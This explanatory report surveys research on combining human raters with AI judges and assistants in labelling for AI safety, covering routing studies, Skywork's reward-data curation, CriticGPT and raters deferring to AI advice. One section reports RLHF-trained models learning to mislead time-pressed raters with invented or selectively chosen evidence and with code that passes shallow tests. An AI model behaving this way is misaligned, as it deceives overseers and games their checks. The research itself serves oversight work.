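Routing works only if people get some items right that the AI gets wrong, and the developer can tell which ones. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured these two conditions separately. They collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, with tasks that included spotting deception by AI models and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Three people judged each item, and the researchers compared their most common answer with the answer from Anthropic's Sonnet model.

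| Who was right | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Both | 49.8% |
| Only the people | 12.7% |
| Only Sonnet | 15.5% |
| Neither | 22.0% |

Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time and the people 62.5%. A perfect router, which always picked the right answer when either Sonnet or the people had it, would score 78.0%. Pairing people with a model also offered more room for improvement than pairing two models, because Sonnet's errors were more like those of Google's Gemini than like people's.

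The real routers achieved almost none of this potential. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures, and human and AI answers. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the routers scored 0.3 points lower on average than the better single source.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, with routing raising accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. On their three deception tests, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Jain and colleagues' case was unusually favourable because their confidence score tracked accuracy well and people could do the task by searching the web.

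Developers can also use disagreement among AI judges to decide which items to send to people. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, had three AI judges compare pairs of corrected sentences and then gave 100 of the pairs to four people. Where the people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it 77.4% of the time if the AI judges had been unanimous, but only 57.9% if they had split two to one. The people also agreed less on the pairs that split the AI judges, so a developer may need several human labels for each of those pairs.

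More labels won't help if the disagreement comes from different values. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that the system then has to choose which person or model to ask, not just whether to ask a human. *Who Should We Listen to More?* addresses this by spending a limited budget for human feedback on selected comparisons and judging the result by how well it serves different kinds of users. For the grieving user who might want a religious reply, it matters a great deal whether the item goes to a religious rater.

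### Skywork's 40 million comparisons

A developer can also use human labels to teach AI judges to label the rest. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this at the Chinese company Skywork AI in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Checking them all by hand, at one minute each, would take about 667,000 hours.

The project began with roughly a million comparisons, which the team worked through in eight rounds. For each comparison, a language model described the type of task, how subjective and controversial the choice was, what the user seemed to want, and how to judge the answers. Human annotators then checked some of the comparisons under strict rules. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could also consult AI models about other matters, but they had to make the final decision themselves.

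These human-verified comparisons became the "gold" data, and AI judges labelled a larger "silver" set. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on the silver data and tested it on the gold data. For each gold comparison, they then retrieved similar ones that had not yet been checked, taking more where the model did worse. If the model chose the wrong answer, they retrieved eight. If it gave the right answer a probability p above 50%, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. For example, they retrieved three comparisons at a probability of 70% and one at 95%.

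The AI judges labelled these new comparisons. Before each decision, they received similar cases that people had already decided. Several models voted, and the researchers randomised the order of the answers.

People did no labelling in the second stage, which covered the remaining tens of millions of comparisons. These already had labels, mostly from AI models, and the task was to find the ones worth keeping. The AI judges decided the label only if the best reward model from the first stage disagreed with the existing one, and they were again given human-labelled examples.

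The team also trained a separate reward model only on human-verified data. Another filter kept comparisons whose original label agreed with this model and with either the AI judges or the best first-stage reward model. In the end, 26 million of the 40 million comparisons remained. People had verified at most a million, or 2.5% of the 40 million, and probably far fewer, because AI judges labelled much of the first stage.

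A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the 26 million comparisons, averaged 85.8 across seven tests. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

To test whether the amount of data or its quality explained this, the researchers used an earlier version of the collection with 16 million comparisons. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons gave no improvement over the starting model, while adding curated ones kept improving the results. A model trained on 290,000 curated comparisons, 1.8% of the 16 million, outperformed the previous best open model. The scaling law for comparisons assumes that each new comparison carries information about real quality, but much of the uncurated data apparently carried little.

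The reward model improved further when the researchers reversed the labels on the rejected comparisons, so that the losing answer became the winner, and added these comparisons to the training data. The filter had therefore found many wrong labels, not just pairs that were hard to judge.

In a smaller, single-round experiment, filtering new comparisons with AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points over AI labelling without them.

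The quality of the human work depended heavily on what the annotators had to work with.

| What annotators could use | Average reward-model score |
|---|---|
| No new data | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the AI-written description and guidelines | 72.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, AI assistants and the full rules | 74.2 |

The annotators' comparisons in the three groups already differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them, so the first gain of 0.4 points may not be a real improvement. The gain of 3.2 points with the full set of tools is much harder to explain this way. A developer who pays people to choose quickly between two answers may get almost no benefit from human labels, even if the same people could do good work with more help.

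### Wrong answers that convince people

Help matters more when raters can't judge an answer unaided. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that if developers carry on training anyway, models can learn to mislead raters. The experiment used small models that are now old, but it still demonstrates the problem clearly.

The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged the models' output from before and after RLHF. They had three minutes to decide which of two options was correct for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They earned more for correct judgements. The researchers knew which answers about the passages were right because other people had worked them out without a time limit, and they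 could check the programs by running them through a full set of tests.

RLHF made people approve answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but barely made the answers more correct. With a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, people accepted 70.2% of wrong answers about passages, up from 46.7%. With one trained on judgements of this task, they accepted 65.1%, up from 41.0%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points.

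The models learned to support wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tried. Nobody had told them to mislead anyone. There wasn't enough human data to train a reward model for programming, so the models were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests available. This imitated the raters, who typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own.

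More time would help, since people without a time limit supplied the correct answers about the passages. But the reward model for that task was trained on judgments made without a time limit, and the resulting policy still misled people in a hurry. Giving people unlimited time during data collection doesn't guarantee that users will notice mistakes later.

### OpenAI's critique model

An AI assistant can point out problems that a rater would otherwise miss. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to critique code.

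A critique of a program is hard to judge if you don't know what is wrong with the program. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which kept the bugs from being too obvious. They then ranked several critiques of the modified code, knowing what a good one should mention. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

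CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT reported more bugs that didn't exist, and a rater who believes such a report may mark down a good answer.

In another test, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added them. These teams wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented problems. The people were most useful for removing those problems.

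OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially, compared with 6% when a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques.

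This is good evidence that a critic can find bad labels, but the comparison exaggerates how much the critic improves a reviewer's judgement. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and those answers may have been worse than the rest. Some reviewers may also have believed incorrect critiques.

### Better judgement or deference

If an assistant is more accurate than a rater, the rater can become more accurate by copying it. An increase in raters' average accuracy therefore doesn't show that they are judging better.

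In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People answered once alone and again after talking to a language model. The model's own answer was right on three of the four questions, and participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right.

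Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which looks like a success. But a person who always copied the model's answer would have scored 75%.

A comparison with the model alone still doesn't show where people went wrong. For that, the researcher has to separate the items the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. Suppose raters working alone are right on a share h₁ of the first group and h₀ of the second. If they copy the AI on a random share d of all items and judge the rest as before, their accuracy becomes

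when the AI is right: h₁ + d × (1 − h₁)

when the AI is wrong: h₀ × (1 − d)

Copying the AI's answer helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong, so copying can't explain a rise in accuracy in cases the AI gets wrong.

Shi and colleagues' study of 416 raters tested different ways of dividing the work between people and AI. In one version, raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation. In another, Gemini broke the task into smaller questions and suggested answers where its confidence was high. The table gives the accuracy of three-person groups, with some figures calculated from the study's other results.

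| Help | All items | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Three answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

Average accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the models' errors. The formula gives a rough estimate of how much they deferred to the models. Copying Sonnet on 44% of items would lower accuracy from 36.7% to 20.6% when Sonnet is wrong and raise it from 76% to about 87% when Sonnet is right. The assisted raters reached only 84%, slightly worse than this mixture of copying and unaided judgement. With Gemini, copying on 40% of items would give about 87%, and the actual figure was 89%, so judgement improved only slightly at most.

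These estimates are approximate because "right" and "wrong" refer to answers the models gave separately, not to the exact advice raters saw. The study also wasn't designed to prove that the help caused the differences. But the pattern is worrying for safety work. Raters' accuracy on detailed unsafe plans by AI agents fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet's answers and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions.

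Showing raters alternative answers didn't prevent the problem. They saw Sonnet's three answers in random order, with no sign of which was its top answer. On a test about lying models, when the top answer was wrong and another was right, raters who picked one of the listed answers chose the right one only 11% of the time. They may have found the explanation for the wrong answer more persuasive.

Help has worked better when it gives raters material to think about without a conclusion to copy. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of their fact-checking assistant on the sentences it was least sure about. When the assistant showed its evidence, reasoning and verdict, raters were more accurate if it was right and significantly less accurate if it was wrong. When it showed only search results and quotations from web pages, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences it had judged correctly,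 and from 61.5% to 64.0% on those it had misjudged. The second increase could be due to chance, but accuracy showed no sign of the drop that copying would produce.

Combining this help with routing raised accuracy on the whole set of sentences from 89.3% with unaided raters to 91.3%. But the assisted raters took part later, and some had already practised. In a still later round, combined accuracy was 90.3% with practised raters working without help. The evidence that had helped these raters a few weeks earlier no longer improved their judgement, and showing them the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made it worse.

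Showing people arguments for both sides had mixed results. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study moved less towards the model's answer if they first read an argument for each option, and they did better on questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy was no higher than the model's. Opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt in Jain and colleagues' version.

Researchers can plant errors in an AI assistant's output instead of waiting for it to make mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, and some ratings contained deliberate errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They rarely changed their own ratings, even when they recognised that the AI was wrong. Measuring whether people notice an error can therefore give a different result from measuring whether it affects their final label.

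A good experiment would assign raters to conditions at random and record their own answers before they see the AI's advice. It would include enough AI errors to analyze separately, because an assistant that is right 95% of the time gives raters few chances to show independent judgement. But if half the advice is wrong, raters may become more suspicious than they would be in normal work. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment as raters gain experience and whenever the assistant changes.

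Even this measures the labels rather than the policy, which is what the developer wants to improve. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would compare policies trained with and without critiques for the raters, but they found it too expensive. They warn that critics could remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones, which might make the policy worse. The Skywork experiment comes closer because it measured reward models, which improved most when annotators had search engines and AI assistants, but it didn't separate the effects of the two.
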